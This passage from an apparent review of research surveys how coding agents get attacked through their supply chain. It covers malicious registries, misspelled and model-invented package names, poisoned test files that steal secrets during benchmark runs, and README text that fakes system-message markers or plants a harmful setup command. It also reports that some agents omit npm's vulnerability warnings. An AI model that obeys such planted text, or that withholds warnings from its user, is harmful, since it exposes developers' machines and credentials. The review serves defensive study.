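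Sonnet caught the registry with an internet address in all 10 runs in Copilot CLI but missed it in all 10 in Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf attribute this to Copilot CLI's standing instructions, which put more emphasis on security. But Sonnet caught the build file attack in 10 runs in Claude Code and none in Copilot CLI. On the two hardest kinds of false name, it caught 55 of 60 in Copilot CLI and 37 of 60 in Claude Code.

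The results therefore don't show which product is safest. A developer who used Sonnet and chose Claude Code because of the first comparison would have been less protected against the more realistic version of the same attack. A harness's standing instructions can change with any update, and Cursor's results are for whichever models it picked in June 2026. A safety result for a model in one harness may not hold in another.

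### Warnings that come too late

Agents often noticed a problem only after they had installed the package. Across the four tests that used ten false names each, they ran an installation command with a false name 91 times, and in 68 of those runs they then warned the user or corrected the mistake. Bagmar and Saraf still counted these runs as failures. A malicious install script would have run before the warning, and removing the package would not undo any theft of credentials.

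The figure of 68 probably makes the agents look safer than they are. Nobody had registered the false names, so the installations failed, which was a strong hint that something was wrong. If an attacker had registered a name, the installation would have succeeded and the agent would have had less reason to recheck the name. Bagmar and Saraf make the same point about a misspelled Rust package, which two models corrected only because the build failed.

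A late warning is more useful when the package has a known flaw but no malicious code. The flaw does harm only if the program uses the affected part and an attacker finds a way to exploit it, so the developer has time to install a newer version before releasing the program. Opus gave such a warning in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. No other model gave one in any run.

An agent can also leave out a warning that a developer would have seen. After an installation, npm automatically reports known flaws. When Bagmar and Saraf asked Opus and GPT-5.5 to install 20 flawed JavaScript packages, Opus relayed npm's warning all 20 times and GPT-5.5 relayed it once. A developer working by hand would have seen the 19 warnings GPT-5.5 left out on the screen, although many people have learned to ignore them. The package managers for Python and Rust print no such report, and neither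 model mentioned a flaw when installing 20 flawed packages with each manager.

Even if an install runs malware, a developer who finds out an hour later is much better off than one who never does, because they can revoke stolen keys and disconnect the machine.

### Instructions, reviews and automatic checks

Since the models could recognise many of these attacks, the easiest remedy is to tell them what to look for. Bagmar and Saraf tried this on the three OpenAI models with the registry hidden in the dependency list. Without advice, the models missed the attack in all 15 runs. They caught it in 5 of 15 runs after a general reminder to be careful about security, 13 after an instruction to verify names and sources, and 14 after an explicit rule about unfamiliar registries. Part of the gain may be chance, because the same models had caught the same attack without advice in 9 of 30 runs of the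 main experiment.

None of these instructions changed how often agents installed versions with known flaws. One agent remarked that a version was quite old but installed it anyway. When Bagmar and Saraf told Sonnet to check versions against known flaws, it refused a flawed package in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10, though they tested only one package. The models seem to check little beyond what the instruction mentions, so a developer would have to anticipate the attack.

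Sonnet installed the malicious package from the local registry in all 10 runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review of what it had just installed, Sonnet found the package every time and recommended removing it, but the code had already run. The user also asked whether anything looked off, which invited Sonnet to find something, and Bagmar and Saraf don't report how often it raises false alarms when asked the same question about a clean project.

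Bagmar and Saraf recommend a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Claude Code and some other harnesses support hooks, which are programs that the harness runs at fixed points, such as before each command. They wrote a hook of about 400 lines that checks every command for installing Python packages. It compares package names with those of popular packages, confirms that the package exists and isn't brand new, looks for altered settings and for unapproved registries in the command and the dependency list, and searches a database of known flaws. If it finds a problem, it blocks the command and returns the reason to the agent.

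Bagmar and Saraf's hook caught 10 of the 11 scenarios they tried it on. It missed the one in which an error message recommends a package, because that package exists on PyPI and looks ordinary. The agents had caught that attack every time, so the hook and the model complement each other. But Bagmar and Saraf built the hook for these scenarios, and they acknowledge that the result measures how well they built it, not how well it would handle attacks it wasn't built for. The hook also doesn't check install commands that don't name the packages.

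The hook's false alarms could be a bigger obstacle in practice. Its checks on names and sources flagged only 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages, all with names one letter away from another popular package's, but the test didn't cover less popular packages. The hook would also block the PyTorch registry, which thousands of legitimate projects use, because it approves only PyPI's own servers unless someone adds an exception.

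In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) point out another gap. An agent can write a dependency straight into a project file without running an installation command. Their own tool, also called YUL, checks the file before the harness saves it and rejects packages that don't exist and versions older than the latest release. Among runs in which the agent had written an outdated version, YUL got it to switch to the latest in 93% with Claude Opus 5.5 and 96% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

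In the same experiment, DeepSeek sometimes flagged YUL's correction as a suspected prompt injection, including in 9 of 30 runs on one type of project file. Its harness, OpenCode, had presented the correction as an error without identifying its source. Claude Code labels such messages as coming from a hook and instructs the model to treat them as coming from the user, and Opus accepted them.

Requiring the latest release is risky too. In 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular Python package, and people downloaded them more than 119,000 times in under three hours, according to Bagmar and Saraf. During those hours, requiring the newest version would probably have steered agents towards a malicious one.

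### Whether an agent makes the developer less safe

The experiment had no human control group, so it can't test Bagmar and Saraf's argument that agents remove a useful pause before installation. But one can still go through the attacks and consider what a developer following the README would have done.

A developer who copies a command with an obvious misspelling installs the wrong package unless they spot the mistake. Agents avoided the wrong package in 99% of runs, and few people would do better. When the error was a missing hyphen, agents avoided it in 80% of runs, which may still be better than a developer who pastes the command without reading it. Agents also do better when the danger is typing errors, since thousands of people installed Tschacher's harmless decoys by mistake.

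When a project specifies a flawed version of a dependency, using an agent is about as risky as installing it by hand, because a person and an agent who both follow the instructions install the same version. The agent is riskier only if it hides a warning from the package manager.

The untrusted registries offer the strongest support for the claim that agents add risk. Six of the nine pairings never stopped at an odd web address in the README's installation command. A careful developer might, though how many developers would is unknown. If the address is inside the dependency list, the developer has to open the list to see it, and surveys suggest that most don't routinely review their dependencies. An agent that reads every file could easily be safer than a developer against that attack.

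*package security problems for ai agents* (2026) describes the attack surface of an unattended agent as identical to that of ordinary install-script malware, but says people will probably discover an infection later because nobody is watching. It also says that agents often have more credentials than an ordinary developer's environment.

### Comparisons from real projects

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people, though on a different task. It examined 117,062 dependency changes in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories, drawn from pull requests (proposed edits to a project) written by either people or agents. When adding or updating a dependency, agents chose a version with an already published flaw in 2.46% of cases (924 of 37,574), compared with 1.64% for people (659 of 40,110).

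The agents' rate was 1.5 times the human rate, and in 87% of the agents' bad choices a fixed version was already available. Their mistakes were also harder to undo. The nearest safe version was a major upgrade in 37% of cases, compared with 13% for people, and a major upgrade may require changes to the program. Overall, agents introduced 98 more vulnerable dependencies than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced.

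Singla and colleagues don't know whether agents and people were working on similar tasks. The tasks probably differed, since the human pull requests changed nearly ten dependencies each on average and the agents' changed fewer than two. People may have been doing more of the large clean-ups that remove old packages, which would explain much of the gap in fixes. Agents and people also introduced critical flaws at almost the same rate per dependency, and the extra flaws from agents had lower severity ratings.

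Bagmar and Saraf's own result on flawed versions probably doesn't explain these numbers, though they present it as the mechanism. In their experiment the attacker chose the version and the agent failed to object, whereas in the pull requests the agent often chose the version itself. A better explanation, from Sharma and colleagues, is that the model recalls an outdated version from its training data. They gave agents 60 programming tasks with no attacker involved. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote an outdated version in 29% of the runs in which it used the expected package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. Neither model did so with npm or PyPI packages, because the agents almost always let the package manager look up the current version. An outdated version isn't necessarily a vulnerable one, so these rates aren't comparable to the 2.46%.

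Agents do at least as well as people in some comparisons. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) looked for weaknesses in code written by agents and by people, and found passwords or keys left in the code in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones. With all the agents taken together, no type of weakness was significantly more common in their code than in people's.

There is also evidence that agents install unverified packages inside large companies. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes a report on research at an Israeli startup. The researchers searched 6,214 web domains of defence contractors and other big companies for llms.txt files, which websites publish as guides for language models. On 120 sites, these files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered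 a few of the names and uploaded packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them.

The first signal, from a Fortune 500 company, arrived within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Records of which program started each installation showed that the agents Claude, Codex and Hermes were involved. The report doesn't include the number of people who installed the same packages by hand. But since few developers read files meant for language models, at least some of these companies would probably not have run the code without an agent.

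### Newer models

Anthropic has since released newer models than those in Bagmar and Saraf's experiment, including the Opus 5.5 that Sharma and colleagues tested, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with them. The exact counts reflect the agents as they were in June 2026. Harness makers can also add checks at any time, which could change the results even if the models stay the same.

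Shan's is the most similar later study. In its main part, agents almost never looked at evidence of a package's origin. In a smaller supplement with three more capable models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6), agents looked at such evidence before installation in only one of 194 runs, although about half of the projects contained some. No agent in the whole study verified a signature. Shan measured missing precautions, not successful attacks, and also had no human control group. The agents had no internet connection, so most installations failed.

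## Package names that models invent

Slopsquatting means registering a package name that a language model has invented, so that anyone who installs the package gets the attacker's code. According to Park's 2025 Trend Micro report, *Slopsquatting*, Seth Larson coined the term as a play on typosquatting.

The attacker in Bagmar and Saraf's experiment had to edit the project's files. A slopsquatter doesn't need to touch the project or contact the developer, because the model supplies the false package name. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar term for a different attack, in which the attacker plants text in an agent's guidance files to steer the agent to a package the attacker has chosen.

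### From an invented name to an installed package

The attacker first asks one or more models many ordinary programming questions and checks which of the recommended packages are missing from PyPI or npm. The attacker then publishes malware under some of the missing names. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews a first upload. Later, a developer asks a similar question and the model produces the same name in an installation command or an import statement. The developer or an agent installs the package, and the malware runs.

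The attacker's main expense is querying the models, which *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) puts at about $1,160 for a search on the scale of that study. The attack also depends on models inventing the same name repeatedly, since a name that one model produces once is unlikely to reach a victim.

Park describes asking OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to write a simple web application. The program crashed, and the tool suggested installing a missing package to fix it. PyPI had no package of that name, so the installation failed. If an attacker had registered that name, the suggested fix would have run the attacker's code.

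### How often models invent names

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models from 2023 and 2024 invented package names in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of these were each invented by only one model.

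In April 2026 Churilov put the same questions to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. About half the questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. In November he checked the package names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as invented if the package was missing in every check, or if someone had created it only after the model produced its answer.

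He also tried to remove a common kind of false alarm. A Python package can have one name on PyPI and another in code. For example, programs that use the image library Pillow import it as PIL. Such an import is correct even if PyPI has no package by that name.

The table shows two rates for each model. The first is the share of all package mentions that were invented, which is the measure Spracklen and colleagues used. The second is the share of answers with at least one invented name.

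| Model | Package mentions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate on the first measure and the lowest on the second, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money.

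Commercial models seem to have improved little since 2024, when the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59% of its package mentions. The only open model in the new study, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones, but smaller open models may still have much higher rates.

These figures could be too low or too high. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower the rates. The list that Churilov used to recognise import names covers only about 1,157 common ones, so he probably still counted some correct code as a mistake, which would raise the rates.

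All five models invented 104 of the same names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 invented names but account for 42% of the mentions of invented names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once. But an attacker could not register all of them, because four of the JavaScript names belong to a section of npm where only one organisation can publish, and PyPI blocks some names too.

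### How often someone registers the names

Churilov sent his list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket on 29 April 2026. The next day he published it by mistake, and it stayed online until 7 November. The mistake let him test whether publishing such a list leads people to register the names.

In about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. They registered 1 of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%). The main test compared 87 published names with 101 similar unpublished ones that four of the five models had invented. People had registered none of the published names and 2 of the unpublished ones.

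Publication therefore had no detectable effect, but the groups were so small that the study could reliably detect only a large rise, such as from 1% to about 10%. The archive containing the list had only 20 downloads, so few attackers may have seen it, and a more widely circulated list could have a larger effect.

Registering an invented name isn't necessarily an attack, because researchers and defenders also reserve such names. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the files in the other 22.

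The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had been used for malware. The models may not have invented these names, since the packages once existed and their names could have been in the training data. npm holds 13 of the names with its own placeholders, so an attacker can't simply take them over. The other ten packages were on PyPI and are no longer there. Churilov considers such names natural targets because models keep suggesting them after a registry has removed the malware.

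### A worked example with 10,000 answers

If developers asked these five models 10,000 programming questions, divided equally among them, about 266 answers would contain at least one invented name. If each of those answers contained exactly one, and people were equally likely to register any invented name, about three of the 266 (1.1%) would contain a name that someone registers within six months. Depending on the model, the figure ranges from two to four per 10,000 answers.

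Even fewer answers would point to malware. The rate would be about one answer in 86,000 if the one package known to have contained malware was the only malicious one, and about one in 3,700 if all 22 uninspected packages were malicious too. Even then, nobody is harmed unless they install the package while the malware is available.

The weakest assumption is that all names are equally likely to be registered. A competent attacker would choose the names that models suggest most often, and one such name could appear in many more answers than the average name. There is little sign of this so far. Only one of the 104 shared names was registered, and its package was empty. But the estimate covers six months in 2026 and could change quickly if attackers became more interested.

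### Whether agents make the same mistake

The models in this study wrote code but didn't run it. An agent can search a registry before it installs a package, or notice that an installation has failed. Churilov left agents out of his study and acknowledges that registry searches could eliminate invented names.

As with misspelled names, a failed installation warns the developer only until an attacker registers the name. Park points out that looking the name up on PyPI has the same weakness, because the search will then find the attacker's package.

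The most relevant test for untrusted repositories is the Celery project that Bagmar and Saraf used as a control. All seven models inferred the missing package name from the code, so none produced a name that an attacker could have registered.

This is reassuring but covers only an easy case, because Celery is well known and has the same name in code as on PyPI. With a package like Pillow, an agent has to know that the two names differ.

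In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) asked two open Llama models for Python code and used an automatic detector to check 823 package names in the answers. It flagged 179 as invented or suspicious, though about a third of the 300 requests were designed to provoke such mistakes. Half of the flagged names did not exist on PyPI. The rest were flagged mostly because of signs such as having no maintainers or no link to GitHub.

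Raj and Sahu describe this second half as squats or low-quality lookalikes, but in many of these cases the model may not have made a mistake. Two names, pil and faiss, account for 46 of the roughly 90 flags, and correct code uses both to import real libraries. The danger is that an agent could see such an import and install the package with exactly that name, which is not the one the code needs. Nobody has shown that the flagged packages are malicious.

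An older test suggests that agents invent fewer package names than models without tools, but still invent some. In 2025 Park gave Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor ten tasks. The agents invented roughly half as many names as the models alone, and Cursor invented even fewer when it had tools for live searches. However, the models had done worst on these ten tasks, so some improvement was likely by chance alone.

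A similar problem arises when a user asks an agent to download a GitHub project by name, because the agent has to work out which account owns it. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this in the command-line version of Cursor with three models, mostly on recent projects. The agent found the right address in 93.4% of runs when it searched the web first, but in only 0.9% when it didn't. It skipped the search in 32% of the runs that produced an address.

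How often an agent searched depended on the model and the wording of the request. In another part of the study, Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes in 155 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% of its runs and was wrong in all the others. Sonnet searched much more often when the user asked it to print the download command than when told to download the project.

These error rates don't apply to packages, because a project's name doesn't indicate who owns it, while a package's name is often visible in the code. Models also do worse on recent projects. Without web access, the models Spira and colleagues tested got the owner wrong 92.4% of the time for recent projects and 0.9% of the time for old, famous ones. With packages too, a search tool helps only if the agent uses it. Getting the owner wrong also matters in itself, since a developer who asks for a well-known project could end up with a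 stranger's copy.

Agents may have few opportunities to invent a package name when they work on existing code. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of the changes agents proposed added a new library, or 2.8% for Python. Agents usually have even less need to come up with package names when they set up a stranger's project, because most projects list their dependencies.

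For that task, invented names probably add little to the risk a developer already faces. They add more when the list is missing or the developer wants something new. A person working without AI may also guess a wrong name, as thousands did when they tried to install urllib2 in Tschacher's experiment. A developer who copies a chatbot's suggestion faces the same invented names as an agent, but can look at the package's page before installing it.

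### An invented name that spread to 237 projects

In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, registered an npm package called react-codeshift. Nobody had published a package with that name before, but 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for agents to run it. Eriksen explains in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that a model had apparently combined the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

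The name came from one batch of 47 AI-written "skills" (files that tell agents how to do a particular kind of job) uploaded in October 2025. Other people copied the files, and one translated them into Japanese, all without checking that the package existed.

New npm packages usually get a burst of downloads from automated scanners on the first day and then none, but this one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these downloads to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, though download counts don't show who or what made them. The package was empty, so it did no harm.

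The agents in this case got the package name from skills that presented it as a normal instruction. One model had made up the name months earlier. Measuring how often models invent names doesn't capture how one mistake can reach many agents through copied files. The tool that runs such packages asks for confirmation before downloading them, but Eriksen expects most people to agree as readily as agents do.

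### Checks on existence and age

Bagmar and Saraf's hook checks whether a package exists and how old it is. These checks also work against invented names, but an attacker can defeat both by registering a name and waiting 30 days. Some other tools compare each package with a database of known malware, as Sharma and colleagues note, but this works only after someone has discovered the malware.

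## Agents told to build, test or repair a poisoned project

Checks on package names and registries don't help if the malicious code is in the project itself. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents run such code while doing ordinary work. Its benchmark, CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), keeps the attack nearly constant and varies the task the user gives the agent, the wording of the request and the user's standing instructions.

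The attacker in this scenario can change any file in the project by getting a malicious contribution accepted or by taking over a contributor's account. A fake recruiter who wrote the whole project also controls every file. The planted code runs when a person or program executes the file that contains it, so the attack doesn't require the agent to mistake text for an instruction.

### Twenty projects and four jobs

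Zhu and colleagues chose 20 popular GitHub projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. The projects include the web framework React and the video downloader youtube-dl. Each had a build or package file, a set of tests, and at least one resolved bug report and one resolved feature request.

Zhu and colleagues gave the agent one of four jobs: install and run the project, run its tests and make sure they passed, fix the reported bug, or add the requested feature. They planted the malicious code in the project's build or package file for the installation job and in a test file for the other three.

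The code read a file that stood in for the user's secrets and sent it to a mock server. In half of the runs, all of this code was in the poisoned file. In the other half, the poisoned file only started a script deep inside a hidden folder with a harmless-sounding name.

To find realistic wordings, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,296 requests from screenshots on social media, kept 635 and sorted them into 15 styles. They tested a plain wording and three of these styles: chatty and vague, very short, and hurried with typing errors. They ran the agent with no standing instructions, with ordinary skills published on GitHub, or with those skills plus security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code.

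These choices make 48 combinations. Testing each one on 20 projects with two forms of the malicious code took 1,920 runs, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Codex. The agent worked in an isolated container and could run any command without asking for permission.

An attack succeeded if the mock server received the contents of the file. To count alerts, GPT-4o read a record of each run and judged whether the agent had identified the planted code as suspicious, warned the user or refused to run it. An alert counted even if it came after the theft, so a run could include both a successful attack and an alert. Two people also labelled 192 of the runs. They and GPT-4o each counted 20 alerts but disagreed on six runs.

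### Results by job

The table gives the results for about 480 runs of each job. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which reflect the uncertainty from the limited number of runs.

| Job | Attack success rate | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% (41.1–50.0) | 9.4% (7.1–12.3) |
| Install and run the project | 24.9% (21.2–28.9) | 34.9% (30.7–39.2) |
| Add a feature | 14.8% (11.9–18.2) | 1.5% (0.7–3.0) |
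| Fix a bug | 8.6% (6.4–11.5) | 1.3% (0.6–2.7) |

The attack succeeded about five times as often when the agent ran the tests as when it fixed a bug. Zhu and colleagues report a difference of 4.5 times, but the ratio of their success rates is 5.3.

The researchers describe test runs as a silent attack surface because attacks often succeeded and agents seldom raised an alert. Alerts were even rarer when agents fixed bugs or added features. The main difference is probably that these agents executed the poisoned file less often. An agent fixing a bug may run only the tests related to that bug and never load the file.

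Most of the failed attacks failed by luck, not because the agent noticed them. In at least 45% of the test runs and 90% of the bug fixes, the attack failed without the agent raising an alert. The agent may have run other tests or failed to get the tests started.

### Setup files and test files

Zhu and colleagues argue that agents inspect setup files but treat test files as something to execute. They illustrate this with two runs on axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, both using conversationally worded requests. When the user asked for help installing the project, the agent read the package file, noticed a suspicious install script and warned the user before running anything. The malicious code did run when the user asked the agent to get the tests to pass. The agent ran the tests, read the poisoned helper file, and kept fixing and rerunning the tests without comment.

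This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the two jobs used different poisoned files. An install script that contacts an unknown server is a well-known warning sign. Test code for a web library often starts servers and sends requests, so the same command looks less suspicious there. The planted code may also run more reliably from a test file than from a build file. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give agents both jobs with the same poisoned file. The axios example also covers only one run of each job, and a repeat might have gone differently.

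Zhu and colleagues also recorded whether the agent had read the poisoned file, but they report this only for runs without standing instructions. The success rates in those runs were 44.7% for tests (71 of 159) and 29.6% for installation (48 of 162), which differ slightly from the rates above.

In the test runs, the agent read the file 72.3% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those cases, or 37.1% of all runs. The total success rate was 44.7%. The other 7.6 percentage points, about a sixth of all successes, came from runs in which the agent never read the file. The table below gives the numbers of runs.

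| Job | Successes when the agent read the file | Successes when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Install and run the project | 37 of 140 (26%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| Run the tests | 59 of 115 (51%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

During installation, the attack succeeded about half as often if the agent had read the file. This supports the idea that agents inspect setup files, though 22 runs is a small number. In the test runs, the attack succeeded more often if the agent had read the file. A likely explanation is that agents open test files after a test has failed, when the malicious code may already have run. In the axios example, the agent started the tests before it opened the poisoned file. The 51% therefore doesn't show that agents looked at the code, judged it harmless and then ran it.

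All 63 alerts in these runs came from agents that had read the file. So an agent has to read the file to recognise the attack, and it has to do so before running the tests.

### The wording of the request

The wording of the request affected the attack's success rate less than the job did. The attack succeeded in 25.8% of runs with the plain wording, 26.5% with the hurried one, 21.1% with the chatty one and 20.5% with the very short one. After Zhu and colleagues adjusted for the job and the standing instructions, only the very short wording differed significantly from the plain one.

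Even that effect may be partly due to chance. Zhu and colleagues picked the three styles because their attack success rates differed most from that of the plain wording in a preliminary experiment, and differences selected this way tend to shrink in later tests. The largest drop in attack success shrank from 10.6 percentage points in the preliminary experiment to 5.3 in the main one, and the largest rise shrank from 7.3 points to 0.7.

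Zhu and colleagues give two contradictory explanations for the effect of short requests. In one passage they suggest that a vague request makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly and discover the poisoned file, but in another they say that the agent simply does less. The second explanation fits better, because short requests didn't lead to more alerts. Their example is a request to add a feature to QMK, keyboard software. With the plain wording, the agent used 52 tool commands, six of them to run tests, and triggered the malicious code. With the short wording, it used 37, two of them to run tests, and never reached the poisoned tests.

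However, short requests didn't make feature work safer on average. The attack succeeded in 15.8% of feature runs with the short wording and 14.2% with the plain one. One reason may be that agents fixing bugs or adding features received the full text of the original report whatever the wording, so a short request left out little. The whole reduction came from installation, where the attack's success rate fell from 28.7% to 13.3%, and tests, where it fell from 51.3% to 41.7%.

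Vague requests are a poor defence if they work by making the agent do less of its job. Zhu and colleagues instead recommend software that rewrites every request into a clear standard form before the agent sees it. Their results give little reason to expect this to help, since the attack succeeded more often with the plain wording than with two of the three alternatives.

### Security rules in the standing instructions

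Adding security rules to the ordinary skills raised the alert rate from 10.1% to 14.8%. The attack success rate fell only from 25.5% to 22.3%, a drop that could be due to chance, and it was 22.6% with no standing instructions. Zhu and colleagues say the alert often came too late to stop the theft.

The security rules reduced successful attacks more during installation than during testing, a difference these averages don't show. During installation, successful attacks fell from 42 to 30 in 160 runs, and alerts rose from 50 to 68. In the test runs, successful attacks fell from 78 to 69. The rules may work best when the agent already tends to inspect the file, but there were too few runs to be sure.

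For bug fixes, the attack succeeded in 4% of runs without standing instructions, 10% with ordinary skills and 12% when the security rules were added to those skills. The skills may have led the agent to run more tests, though Zhu and colleagues don't examine this.

It is also unclear whether security rules make other agents raise more alerts. In smaller sets of runs, GPT-5.5 in Codex raised 40 alerts in 320 runs both with and without the rules. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenCode with GPT-5.4 raised none in either condition. These zero counts are suspicious because both agents had raised alerts when they had no standing instructions, and technical errors spoiled many of these runs.

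Bagmar and Saraf had more success with instructions that named the specific problem, such as unfamiliar registries. A similar instruction here would tell the agent to read the test files and everything they start before running the tests, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test one.

### Other agents and models

The next table compares attack success rates for four pairings of harness and model, all without standing instructions.

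| Job | GPT-5.4 in Codex | GPT-5.5 in Codex | GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 44.7% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Install and run the project | 29.6% | 23.8% | 12.2% | 7.6% |
| Add a feature | 11.9% | 15.6% | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| Fix a bug | 4.4% | 10.6% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

Running the tests was the riskiest job for every pairing, but with OpenCode and Claude Code, the difference in risk between testing and installation was small enough to be due to chance.

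The harness again made a large difference. Across all four jobs, the attack succeeded in 22.6% of runs with GPT-5.4 in Codex and 7.7% with the same model in OpenCode. Claude Code had the lowest rate, at 6.6%. More frequent warnings can't explain why it did better than Codex with GPT-5.4, because it raised alerts in slightly fewer runs (8.5% against 10.5%).

An agent can also avoid an attack by failing at its job, and the benchmark's data on completed jobs are too unreliable to rule this out. In one table, Claude Code completed none of its 610 jobs without standing instructions but 16% of those with ordinary skills, which suggests a fault in the runs or the scoring. Two tables give different completion rates, 64.3% and 36.8%, for Codex with GPT-5.4 under the same condition. These results therefore do not establish that Claude Code recognises poisoned projects better than Codex does.

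### Unrestricted agents and a simple theft

All of these agents could run commands and use the network without restriction. OpenAI says that Codex, by default, runs commands in a sandbox and has no network access. Those settings would probably have stopped this theft, because the malicious code had to contact a server. The results apply best to developers who have turned such protections off.

The benchmark covers only data theft. Code that deletes the project's files, or changes them so that it runs again later, wouldn't need a network connection.

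The planted code was also easy to recognise once an agent had found it, because Zhu and colleagues used a simple, publicly documented command and didn't disguise it. Contagious Interview's attackers hide their code much better, so agents might raise fewer alerts about a real attack. The projects were famous too, and a model that remembers the original files may find an addition odd, whereas it would have no memory of a recruiter's test. The newest model in the benchmark dates from April 2026, though, and later ones may be more careful.

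### Running the same tests by hand

A developer who typed the usual test command would have executed the same poisoned files. According to pytest's *Writing plugins*, the Python testing tool loads certain helper files from a project's test folders when it starts. Any malicious code in those files then runs, whoever typed the command. A developer would have to open the files first to avoid this, and surveys suggest that few people inspect other people's code so thoroughly.

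The benchmark has no human control group. It also lacks a simpler baseline, in which a script runs each project's normal install and test commands without an agent, to show how often the malicious code runs when nobody is looking out for it. If that rate were close to 100%, an attack success rate of 45.5% would mean that agents avoid many attacks that would succeed against a developer, even if often by accident. If it were close to 45%, the agents would offer almost no protection.

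Until someone makes that comparison, the benchmark is no evidence that an agent makes a test command more dangerous. An agent may well be safer than a developer during installation, because it warned about the malicious code in about a third of runs, while many developers would have run the install command without opening the package file.

An agent adds risk if it runs tests the developer would have skipped. Someone who asks for a small change to a stranger's project may expect the agent only to edit files, but agents often run tests to check their work. In the QMK example, the user asked for a feature and never mentioned tests. A careful developer would have tested the change anyway, so the agent adds the most risk for people who wouldn't have.

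Developers often leave agents to do this kind of work unsupervised. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how much autonomy they gave them in 11 activities. More respondents gave agents high autonomy in testing (53%) than in any other activity, compared with 39% for security and compliance work. However, the type of activity explained only about 2% of the variation in the answers, while differences between developers explained 28%. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the survey's testing category may include writing tests as well as running them.

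Developers who review the agent's code can still miss the theft, because it happens while the agent works and may leave no trace in the code. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

Closer attention to approval prompts would help only a little, because the usual test command gives users almost nothing to judge. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but hardly any of its permission requests, so they do push back when they have enough information.

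## Text in a repository that gives the agent orders

Text in a README has no effect unless a person or agent acts on it. A developer can ignore an odd request there, but an agent may carry it out. A malicious test file, by contrast, does its damage when it runs, whoever starts the test. Google Cloud treats the files that instruct an agent as a separate part of the attack surface, alongside those that execute code, connect the agent to other services or extend it.

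### Why an agent may obey a file

A model receives its input as a single stream of text, in which harnesses use special markers to show where their own instructions end and where the user's request or the contents of a file begin. But *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli et al., 2026) cites research which found that models also judge the source of an instruction by its style and its position in the text. A model can therefore mistake a sentence in a file for an order from the harness if it sounds like one.

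Day and colleagues at the bank Capital One surrounded an order in a README with imitations of the markers that open a system message. In a real system message, each marker reaches the model as one special code. The imitations reached it as several ordinary codes, so they carried no authority. When placed at the end of the README, they still raised the share of agents that obeyed after reading the file from 2% to 20%. The model's reasoning described the passage as system instructions that it had to follow.

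A developer who asks an agent to set up a project wants it to follow the README, so the agent can't protect itself by ignoring every instruction it finds in a file. It has to separate the instructions that serve the request from those that don't, and an attacker can make the difference very small.

### A setup error with a harmful repair

In June 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, published a demonstration in which every instruction looked like part of the task. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) describe asking Claude Code to get a repository for an invented deployment tool running.

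Claude Code installed the dependencies and tried to use the program. The program stopped with an error message that included the command the user had to run first to initialise it. Claude Code ran that command, which started a setup script. The script looked up a value on the internet and executed it as a command, which gave the attacker a live command line on the developer's machine with all the developer's rights. The developer saw only two lines of output, which reported that the platform was initialising and then that it was ready.

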